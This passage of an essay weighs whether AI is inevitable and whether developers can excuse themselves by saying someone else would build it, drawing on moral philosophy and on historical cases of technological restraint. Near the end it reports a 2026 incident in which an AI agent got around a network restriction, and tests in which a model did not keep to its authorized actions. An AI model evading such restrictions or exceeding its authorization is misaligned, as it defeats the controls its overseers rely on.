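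He also argues that humanity should become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding whether to hand over power. We don't yet understand consciousness or value well, so we might unknowingly destroy something important, perhaps permanently. A defender of succession could object that delay might keep billions of happy digital minds from existing, but most of them could still exist later unless the delay lasted forever, whereas people who had handed over all their power could not count on getting it back.

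## Responsibility when someone else would do it anyway

If AI takes power from people and the result is bad, the people who built it may deserve some of the blame. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

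The excuse amounts to this argument:

1. The outcome will come about whatever I do.
2. I am responsible for an outcome only if I could have prevented it.
3. Therefore, I am not responsible for this outcome.

The first premise is the speaker's claim that she cannot prevent the outcome. Drago quotes a version from the Mechanize essay, in which Barnett and colleagues say the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to begin it. The second premise is about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) links a similar principle to everyday pleas such as "I had no choice" and "It was unavoidable."

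### Excuse, justification and mitigation

A driver who hits a parked car during his first heart attack has an excuse, because he did damage but is not to blame for it. A neighbor who breaks a window to rescue a child from a fire has a justification, because breaking it was right. A man who steals because he is badly in debt may have neither, but his debts can mitigate the theft, so that he deserves less blame than a rich thief.

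People use "someone else would do it" in all three ways. Hinton offered it as an excuse. A company that says its rivals would build AI less carefully is offering a justification. An engineer with a sick child and no other job offers might use it in mitigation. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* points out that almost anyone who worked in a death camp could truthfully have said someone else would have taken his place. We may sympathize with those who acted under threat of death, but the threat only mitigates what they did.

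A company that claims to make AI safer than its rivals would is claiming that its choices affect how AI turns out, so it can't then say that it has no responsibility for the result because someone else would build AI anyway.

### Jones and Black

Many philosophers once took it for granted that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a counterexample. A man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere. He watches Jones and will force him, by a threat, a potion or direct control of his brain, if Jones is about to decide differently. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but he is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

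Frankfurt added that natural forces with no will or design could play Black's part. So a developer who builds AI because she finds it fascinating can't excuse herself by saying that technical progress would have made her build it anyway.

Frankfurt also compared two men who have each decided to do something and are then threatened with a terrible penalty unless they do it. One panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear. The other would have given in to the threat but acts on his original reasons. Frankfurt thought only the first had an excuse. His own principle is that a person is not responsible if he acted *only* because he could not have done otherwise.

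Critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, though a very small one. Uzquiano explains in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* that Black needs some early sign that Jones is about to decide differently, and Jones could have given that sign. Frankfurt's defenders doubt that such a small alternative could matter, since the sign might be an involuntary twitch.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen still rejects Frankfurt's conclusion. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* (2025), he argues that people are responsible for what they have done only if they were able to act otherwise on some occasion, which may be an earlier one. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have refused his third drink.

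AI developers can rarely use even van Inwagen's principle to excuse what they do, because they could have acted otherwise. An engineer can resign, and a company can decline to train its next model. Their excuse therefore has to rest on a separate principle about outcomes.

### Acts and outcomes

Van Inwagen defends such a principle too. *Reply to van Inwagen* quotes his view that people are responsible for a fact only if they could at some point have prevented it. If he is right, the excuse's second premise is true. A developer might then be responsible for building a system but not for the fact that the world contains such systems.

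In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) argue that he is wrong about some outcomes and right about others. They use two cases from their 1991 article "Responsibility and Inevitability". In the first, Sam plans to murder a mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him do it if he wavers. Sam shoots the mayor without wavering, so the device does nothing. The mayor would have been shot whatever Sam decided, but Sam seems responsible both for pulling the trigger and for the fact that somebody shot the mayor.

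In the second case, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city, and she does. She is responsible for where in the city it lands, but not for its hitting Washington.

Neither Sam nor Joan could have prevented the outcome, so that alone can't explain why only Sam is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza propose a test with two parts. The person's decision must come from a kind of thinking that could respond to reasons, and the outcome must depend on what she then does. To check the second part, we ignore any backup that was never used but keep everything that actually happened. Without Jack's unused device, the mayor lives if Sam doesn't shoot. But Elizabeth did launch the missile, so it hits Washington whatever Joan does.

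The test separates two situations that developers often describe in the same words. If a company builds a dangerous system and a rival would have started only if the company had stopped, the rival is an unused backup like Jack's device, and the company is responsible for the system's existence. If the rival's system is already running and the company can only make it less harmful, the company is in Joan's position.

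Fischer and Ravizza don't hold people responsible for an outcome if they bring it about only because they believe they can't prevent it. A company that built superintelligence for that reason alone might not be responsible for its existence, though it would still be responsible for the decision to build it. Few companies could honestly claim this, because their founders usually also hope to make money, cure diseases or become famous.

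Inevitability may be a better excuse for failing to prevent something than for doing it. *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* describes John, who sees a child drowning and decides not to help. Unknown to him, the child could not have been saved. John may be responsible for deciding not to try, but apparently not for failing to save the child. A legislator in a small country who ignored AI may be in a similar position, if nothing she did could have changed its course. Fischer later accepted, partly because of a reply by Frankfurt, that the contrast between acts and omissions is less simple than he had first thought.

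### When a small difference is large

The excuse's first premise is often only nearly true. In the earlier example of ten developers, one developer's withdrawal lowered the chance that anyone would build the system by 1.2 percentage points. If the system were certain to cause a disaster that kills a million people, her withdrawal would prevent 12,000 expected deaths. Usually it would save nobody, but about one time in eighty it would save all one million. Even if the system had only a 10% chance of causing the disaster, she would still prevent 1,200 expected deaths.

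People may overlook these deaths because they compare what she does with the whole problem. The philosopher Jonathan Glover describes the same mistake about famine in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover 2003). A charity donor cannot end world hunger, but saving one life matters as much as it would if nobody else were hungry.

Glover also discusses harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes just one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which he calls the principle of divisibility.

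He does not apply this principle to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections. Whether anyone ever builds superintelligence is more like an election, while how much money and talent go into the race is more like the beans.

A developer can also affect when AI arrives, even if it's certain to arrive eventually. Suppose each of the ten developers has a 30% chance of succeeding within ten years, at a constant rate, and they all continue until one succeeds. The first success then takes 2.8 years on average. If one developer withdraws, the average rises to 3.1 years, a delay of nearly four months.

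If each extra month of preparation lowered the chance of the disaster by 0.2 points, this delay would prevent about 7,500 expected deaths. But if the same system would also lead to medicines that save 3,000 lives a month, the delay would result in about 11,000 deaths that the medicines would have prevented. So withdrawing could do more harm than good, but the developer could not say in either case that it would make no difference. She also could not take credit for bringing the medicines sooner while denying responsibility for bringing the danger sooner.

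### George's job offer

Replacing one person with another can make things worse. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist who is in poor health and has young children to support. An older colleague offers to find him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research more enthusiastically.

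Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's well-being, will probably tell George to accept the job because he would feed his family and slow the research down. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) summarizes his complaints that utilitarianism makes people responsible for what others do and is incompatible with keeping one's integrity. If George refuses and his rival develops a worse weapon, a utilitarian counts that against George's choice. Whether George should act on his deepest commitments then depends on how keen his rival is to do the work.

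The objection is powerful, but the people the rival's weapon might kill could reasonably ask why George's integrity should matter more than their lives.

Glover considered a scientist with a similar offer and looked for utilitarian reasons to refuse it. The scientist might do useful research elsewhere, while the other applicant, who cares less about the public good, might not. Refusing on principle could slightly change what colleagues think of weapons work. It would also let her campaign against the laboratory without seeming a hypocrite. If she took the job and worked as slowly as she could, she would have to deceive her colleagues every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of her life.

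These reasons are sometimes outweighed. Glover accepted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job. Fame also matters, since a protest by Bertrand Russell would have had far more effect than one by an unknown researcher. Newspapers around the world reported Hinton's departure from Google, but few would report a junior engineer's.

Glover was skeptical of the question "What if everyone did that?" The scientist can answer that "everyone" should mean everyone *whose replacement would do the same work*. The result would be about the same whether they all accepted the job or all refused it, so the question adds little.

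But the excuse could do harm if the public accepted it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) notes Glover's worry that people who believed the excuse would use it to rationalize terrible behavior. People can easily persuade themselves that they are replaceable when the job pays well.

### A careful laboratory at the frontier

AI developers have made George's argument on a larger scale. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others later that year. In 2021 former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In the constitution it published in 2026 for its AI model Claude, Anthropic calls its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should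 be at the frontier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, so a careful company would fail just like a careless one. On their view, George's restraint would do no good, because the weapon would kill everyone whichever chemist developed it.

A company that relies on this justification needs all of the following to be true:

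- If it stopped, less careful rivals would take over most of its work.
- Its precautions make a disaster less likely, even with systems far more capable than today's.
- It will keep taking these precautions when they become expensive.
- Its presence does not speed up the race by enough to cancel the benefit.
- Its staff and money could not do more good elsewhere, for example in independent safety research or in campaigning for a halt.

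The first condition is plausible for a large and popular field, since even major inventions have often had several people working on them. The third is more doubtful because Anthropic has already weakened its pledge to pause.

The fourth condition could decide the matter. Suppose a careless company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a careful company's would have a 5% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 7.5%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds 3 percentage points to each system's risk, the overall risk is 10.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out, even though its system is still much safer than its rival's.

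This worry has some historical support. People had feared that one company would dominate the field, but Altman wanted an alternative to Google and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, so the field gained two more strong competitors. A defender can answer that careful companies also influence the others. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable rules within nine months. This suggests that the idea spread, but the rules reduce the risk only if companies follow them under pressure.

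Even if all five conditions hold, the company is responsible for what it builds, just as a surgeon who rightly attempts a risky operation is responsible for doing it carefully.

### Harm that people do together

Most AI companies can say that stopping alone would not prevent superintelligence, because their rivals are also building AI systems. If that excused one of them, it would excuse all of them, and nobody would be responsible for an outcome they could have prevented together.

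Fischer and Ravizza describe a case in which Charlie and Betty each shoot a president at the same moment, without knowing about each other. Either bullet alone would have killed the president. If Betty's shot excused Charlie, Charlie's would excuse Betty, and nobody would be responsible for the death. Fischer and Ravizza find this plainly implausible and conclude that both shooters are at least partly responsible.

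The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He identified the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, and a third releases only warm water. The fish would survive if the first two both stopped, so those two are the group that does the harm. The third factory is not part of it, although the fish would also survive if all three stopped.

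Parfit's argument fits an AI race better than it fits George's case. George has no set of harmful acts to join until he or someone else takes the job, whereas several AI companies are already at work. If any one of them could build a system that causes a disaster, and the others would have built one too, the companies are like the two factories.

In *Complicity* (2000), the American philosopher Christopher Kutz held that people are accountable for what they do together if they intentionally do their part, whether or not that part makes a difference. He discussed the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, when more than a thousand planes set the city on fire. The destruction would have been much the same without any one crew, but each crew member knew the plan and meant to contribute.

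An AI company's employees similarly share a plan, so on Kutz's view a programmer who helps train a model shares responsibility for it even if a colleague could have written her code. He did not think they would all have to answer for it in the same way, and an office cleaner has less to answer for than the head of research. His principle applies less well to the race as a whole, because rival companies do not intend to produce a joint result and each would prefer the others to fail. Parfit's argument can cover them because it requires no shared plan.

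We can still ask what any one member should have done. Suppose a tree has fallen on a hiker, and four strangers could lift it together but none could alone. If all four walk past, each can truly say that lifting alone would have been useless. But each could have called to the others, and each made the others' help less useful by leaving. If one had called and the rest had refused, she would have a good excuse. Similarly, an AI company that accepted inspections and publicly offered to stop if its rivals did, but got no reply, would have a better excuse than one that never made the offer.

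### Weizenbaum's tranquilizer and Drago's technocalvinism

People can also avoid such questions by calling a technology inevitable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Users' attachment to it disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it takes responsibility away from everyone who truly believes it. He insisted that people make the decisions about technology.

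Weizenbaum was especially critical of research on speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to monitor conversations. A determinist can point out that phones all over the world now recognize speech despite his objections. This is some evidence that he could not have stopped the technology, but not that the researchers bore no responsibility for it. Even if they were right to develop it, for example because it helps people who cannot type, justifying it would have required them to think about its uses.

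Drago calls the modern form of the excuse "technocalvinism", the belief that technology is preordained and beyond human control, so people are blameless for what they do. He takes the name from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved and who will be damned. Drago thinks technocalvinism grows more tempting as the stakes rise.

The name "technological Calvinism" fits the belief that AI was inevitable, but not the excuse that its builders are therefore not responsible. Calvin thought people sinned by necessity but were to blame because they also sinned willingly. His view is therefore closer to Frankfurt's than to the excuse. A consistent technological Calvinist would say that AI was bound to come and that its builders are still responsible for it.

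The charge that Mechanize disclaims blame is also only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues justify full automation as desirable as well as calling it inevitable. But as Drago points out, in 2025 Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. The company answers that governments will redistribute the new wealth, leaving most people richer than today. However, Barnett has also warned that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

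Drago compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders." In one way the incentives are a weaker excuse, because a soldier who disobeys may face prison or death, while an engineer who turns down an AI company usually just earns less. But a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners knows that obeying will kill them, while an engineer may sincerely believe that her work will save lives. If she is wrong, she may be guilty of nothing worse than poor judgment.

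A determinist can also reply that critics exaggerate how much one person controls. Thousands of researchers, investors, chip makers and customers contribute to AI, and nobody should bear the whole blame for an outcome she could make only slightly less likely. Critics may also single out the people whose names they know. Limited control is a good reason to give most people only a small share of the blame, but each share should be proportional to the person's control. The head of a leading company, who can halt a training run, should bear more than a junior tester, who can only refuse to do her own part.

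## Whether the course of AI can be steered

How much control anyone has over AI depends partly on what they want to change. Steering a technology means deliberately changing at least one of five things:

- Whether people ever build it.
- When they build it.
- In what order it comes relative to other technologies, such as a weapon and the defense against it.
- In what form it comes, such as AI that assists workers or AI that replaces them.
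- Under whose control it comes.

Barnett and colleagues list three failed attempts to restrict a powerful technology. Catholic monarchies censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but could not stop Protestantism from growing. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In all three cases the technology already existed, and the government wanted to decide who used it and for what. The failures suggest that it is hard to control something people can copy easily, but they are weak evidence about whether people could prevent a technology that nobody has built yet.

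Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay and regulate a technology, but argue that people cannot do without it forever if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

### Six cases of restraint

| Technology | Why people wanted it | What governments did | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Deterrence, power over rivals | Treaty of 1968, inspections, protection for allies | Five declared nuclear states in 1968, nine states with the bomb today |
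| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | US renunciation in 1969, treaty of 1972 | The Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Human reproductive cloning | Genetically related children, scientific fame | National bans after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | No confirmed birth in nearly thirty years |
| Heritable gene editing | Children without inherited diseases | Prison for the first scientist to do it, tighter laws | No confirmed births since 2019 |
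| Supersonic airliners | Much shorter flights | End of US funding in 1971, US ban on supersonic civil flights over land in 1973 | The ban lasted over fifty years; President Trump ordered its repeal in 2025 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Cheap, safe refrigerants and sprays | Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Almost complete phase-out, with some illegal production |

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether technology can be steered, because nothing else can do what they do. The bomb clearly did arrive, and quickly. The United States exploded one in July 1945, less than seven years after physicists discovered fission in December 1938. States have had much more success limiting which countries have the bomb. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have it by the 1970s. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) counts about 31 to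 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered, and reports that they abandoned most of them. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

But the states that gave up their nuclear weapons programs did so while other states had the bomb, and some of those nuclear states had promised to protect them. The decisions to give up these programs are therefore weak evidence that every state could have gone without the bomb.

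The treaty on biological weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin admitted the program only in 1992. A ban that nobody can verify may restrain only the countries that would have complied anyway. The treaty probably still did some good, because it made such weapons shameful and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since.

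Cloning and gene editing are different because governments held back without a binding worldwide treaty. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so the obstacle to cloning people is no longer purely technical, though most attempts would fail. That November, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case shows that a norm may still discourage others after one person has broken it. Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that genetic modification of people could make a country more competitive, yet countries barely pursue it, even without an explicit agreement. But any advantage would take a generation to arrive, and Barnett and colleagues discount cloning for much the same reason.

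The supersonic airliner is the weakest of the six cases. Because of Concorde's fuel costs, only two airlines flew it regularly, and both belonged to countries that had paid for its development. The American ban made the economics worse by ruling out routes such as New York to Los Angeles, but we can't tell how many more airlines would have bought Concorde without the ban.

### Passing up a profit

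In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts collects cases in which someone could expect to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to other people. It looks for these cases because people need no restraint to forgo a technology that nobody wants.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases:

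- Geoengineering, in this case spreading particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most experiments.
- Nuclear power could save some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and in the United States safety rules have made plants about ten times more expensive to build.
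- In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Such trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

A few people can steer a field while it is small, as they did with geoengineering. Climate scientists treated research on it as taboo until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A norm that depends on a small community can be strong for decades and then disappear quickly. Such a norm can also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering objected that nobody had shown it to be safe, and their opposition stopped the experiments that might have shown this.

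The large sums are weaker evidence than they look, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone a little, so no company could collect most of its value. A vaccine maker could not have charged the world for all the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI companies expect to sell what they make, so they may be much more tempted to build it. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists ozone-depleting chemicals, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as plausible cases, but the group has not investigated them.

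Grace's own list is longer and rests partly on her guesses about economic value. It includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She adds that valuable technologies often go undeveloped for years even when no one opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans every year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

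She also questions whether dangerous AI is really tempting to build. If a superintelligent system would probably destroy its builders, they have no more reason to build it than to build a useless machine. But as in the two games, their choice depends on what they believe, and many of them think the danger is small or controllable.

### Do people give up only what they can replace?

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can easily restrict a technology when something else works about as well for a similar price. Countries could do without nuclear power, for example, because they had coal, oil, gas and hydropower. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be much harder to restrict, because nothing else could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work.

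Most of the cases above fit this claim fairly well. Travelers could take ordinary jets, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors screen their embryos instead of editing them. But a substitute may not exist until a restriction makes it worth inventing. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and DuPont, their largest producer, mostly stopped looking for alternatives around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, before manufacturers had good replacements for many uses.

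Nuclear weapons are harder to reconcile with the claim. A defender can say that Japan and West Germany had a substitute in an ally's nuclear protection. This explanation works less well for Sweden, which gave up its program even though it was officially neutral. If any feeling of security counts as a substitute, then every country that went without the bomb had a substitute, and no case could count against the claim.

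Strep A vaccines are a better counterexample, since hundreds of thousands of people kept dying even though doctors had antibiotics. But most of those who died were poor, so companies lost little by waiting. How much the decision-makers would lose may matter more than whether society has a substitute.

For some purposes, narrow AI systems could take the place of superintelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can speed up the search for medicines without being able to plan, write or run a business. If people want superintelligence mainly for medicine, these systems might provide much of what they want. Narrow systems would not satisfy a general who expects superintelligence to win wars. People may therefore find it easier to change the form of AI than to give up the most powerful kinds altogether.

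### Technologies nobody remembers

Restraint is also easy to underestimate, because people remember the weapons states built and forget the ones they only planned. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. Verfassungsblog describes these and other cases and warns that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

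Suppose engineers propose 100 dangerous technologies, and people build 60 and abandon 40. If historians remember 90% of those built and 30% of those abandoned, they will remember 54 that were built and 12 that were abandoned. It will seem to them that people build 82% of such technologies, though the true figure is 60%.

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar who wrote *Paths Untaken*, has collected about 160 candidate cases in which a technology was delayed, restrained or abandoned. His list has the same weakness as the lists of simultaneous inventions, since nobody knows how many technologies people considered in all. The reasons for giving up are often disputed too. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States partly to drivers who thought gasoline cars more masculine, but early batteries were heavy and gave a short range, which may explain much more of the decline.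 A few cases, though, had nothing to do with technical limits. People in England went without mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why it is hard to intervene in a technology at the right time. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many jobs, factories and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

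CFCs, for example, came into use around 1930 as a safe replacement for refrigerants that could poison people. Nobody then had reason to worry about the ozone layer, and chemists worked out the danger only in 1974. By then manufacturers had put CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, but governments still overcame this strong lock-in.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct easily, and keeping alternatives available. Governments can also reduce both problems in the dilemma. Like drug regulators, they can require tests to learn about harm earlier, and grant licenses that they can later withdraw to keep their power for longer.

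Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots, and many companies would find it expensive to remove them. Superintelligence, on most accounts, does not exist yet, so nobody's job depends on it, but nobody has been able to study it either. It may still be early enough to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, even if it is late to decide whether people should have chatbots.

### Speeding up the safer technology

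People can also steer AI without stopping its development. One way is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective or safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. This changes the order in which they arrive.

Subsidized solar power is the standard example. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold growth, the price is down to about 11% of where it began (0.8¹⁰). For this to happen, somebody has to buy the early, expensive panels. Space agencies did so first, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then expanded production enormously. Drago cites this kind of early support as a precedent for funding AI that assists workers.

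AI Impacts reports that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, however, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer, so they learned less and costs stopped falling. Subsidies and restrictions can therefore change which technology is cheapest decades later.

But developing a safer technology faster does not remove the dangerous one. Solar power is now among the cheapest sources of electricity, yet the world burned about as much coal in 2025 as it ever has.

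The strategy also works only if people can advance one technology without advancing the other. Research on making AI follow instructions makes it safer, but also more useful and so more profitable, which can draw more money into the race. Tools that find weaknesses in software help both defenders and attackers. Research on checking what a model is doing, or on detecting a secret training run, is easier to do without making models more powerful.

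### What makes AI easier or harder to control

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest details. A few governments could therefore restrict the supply, and the United States has limited sales to China since October 2022. Few companies build the most capable models, and the data centers they need are too large and use too much electricity to hide easily.

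AI Impacts expects the experience with nuclear power to be more relevant if powerful AI needs large, traceable equipment, as nuclear power does. But an inspector can recognize a reactor while it is under construction, whereas a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

The need for so much equipment may also be temporary. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that costs $1 billion to train today could be matched for about $16 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. A limit on computing power would then have to become stricter every year to block the same systems. Limits on chips are therefore better suited to delaying AI, or influencing who gets it first, than to preventing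 it permanently.

Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Each release makes models of that capability much harder to control, though it does not by itself give anyone the means to train a better one.

Rivalry between states makes agreement harder, particularly if each suspects the other of cheating the way the Soviet Union did. Verfassungsblog adds that states have most easily dropped projects that would take a long time, earn nothing along the way and belong to a single institution. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage and belongs to many companies.

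Partial success may not be enough either. AI Impacts points out that someone who worries about nuclear waste can regard two power plants as about twice as bad as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. The nuclear treaty has roughly limited the bomb to nine countries, but a similar limit on superintelligence would do little to reassure someone who thinks it is too dangerous for any country to have.

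### The Senate hearings of 2023–24

Legislators who think AI is inevitable have little reason to consider stopping it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this belief in six AI oversight hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She chose early hearings because, as Winner argued, people have the most choice about a technology when it is new.

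Leach studied about 15 hours of recorded testimony, classifying the witnesses by the interests they represented and sorting passages by theme. She identified three ideas about AI that the participants shared: that it will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies developing it serve the nation's values and interests. In her account, industry witnesses put these ideas forward and senators adopted them.

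William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of proposals to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach also finds the assumption in the testimony of Sam Altman, who contrasted releasing AI gradually with building it in secret and releasing it all at once, but did not mention the option of not building it.

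These quotations show that the belief was present, but not how common it was. Leach quotes only two senators on this and does not count how many agreed or disagreed. She also gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. Her evidence that senators got the idea from industry is weak too. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the image from Dally's testimony. Two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public letter calling for a pause, so the senators had access to the opposite view.

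Blumenthal's remark is also weaker than a claim of inevitability. He predicted that people would not pause, but he may still have thought that they could. He held the hearings to write rules for AI, so he evidently thought that people could choose what form it took.

### Three manifestos

Belief in a fixed future extends beyond industry. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares how three texts describe the future, society, science and people's ability to change course. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. Another is the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in favor of faster technological progress. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination and exploitation.

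They conclude that MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes. MIRI expects catastrophe without a worldwide "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen expects abundance if governments leave markets alone. DAIR expects AI to reinforce existing inequalities unless communities resist and take part in research.

The comparison is useful because it shows how each camp leaves out its opponents' options. But MIRI's argument is not strictly fatalistic, though Oldenburg and Papyshev call it "explicitly fatalistic". Someone who says that a house will burn down unless the fire department comes thinks the fire can be put out. DAIR's view has the same form and explicitly allows for refusing to build a technology. All three texts are better described as forecasts of what will happen by default, combined with a demand to change or protect that outcome.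 One text per camp also can't show what most of its members think, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave open how such ideas reach governments.

Even a warning meant to change the future can make it worse. Technology and Society gives the example of a letter Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, telling President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might soon be possible and urging him to speed up research. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, though Germany never made a sustained effort to build a bomb. People who hear that a dangerous technology is coming may decide that their only defense is to get it first.

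### The pauses of 2026

Three years after Blumenthal doubted that anyone would pause, two leading companies did so briefly. OpenAI announced a two-week training halt on 18 August 2026 and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses delayed new models by only weeks.

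Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, which requires drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. He called the comparison imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in circulation. On 12 September Dario Amodei used it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators give outsiders some influence over AI but do not slow it down by themselves. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asked whether the companies wanted safety or were making a strategic retreat.

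OpenAI stopped again later that month. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that an agent had got around a network restriction on 20 September, and that OpenAI was pausing other training and tool use for its most capable models. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. The decision changed when the public would get such a model, and perhaps in what form, but OpenAI had already built this one.

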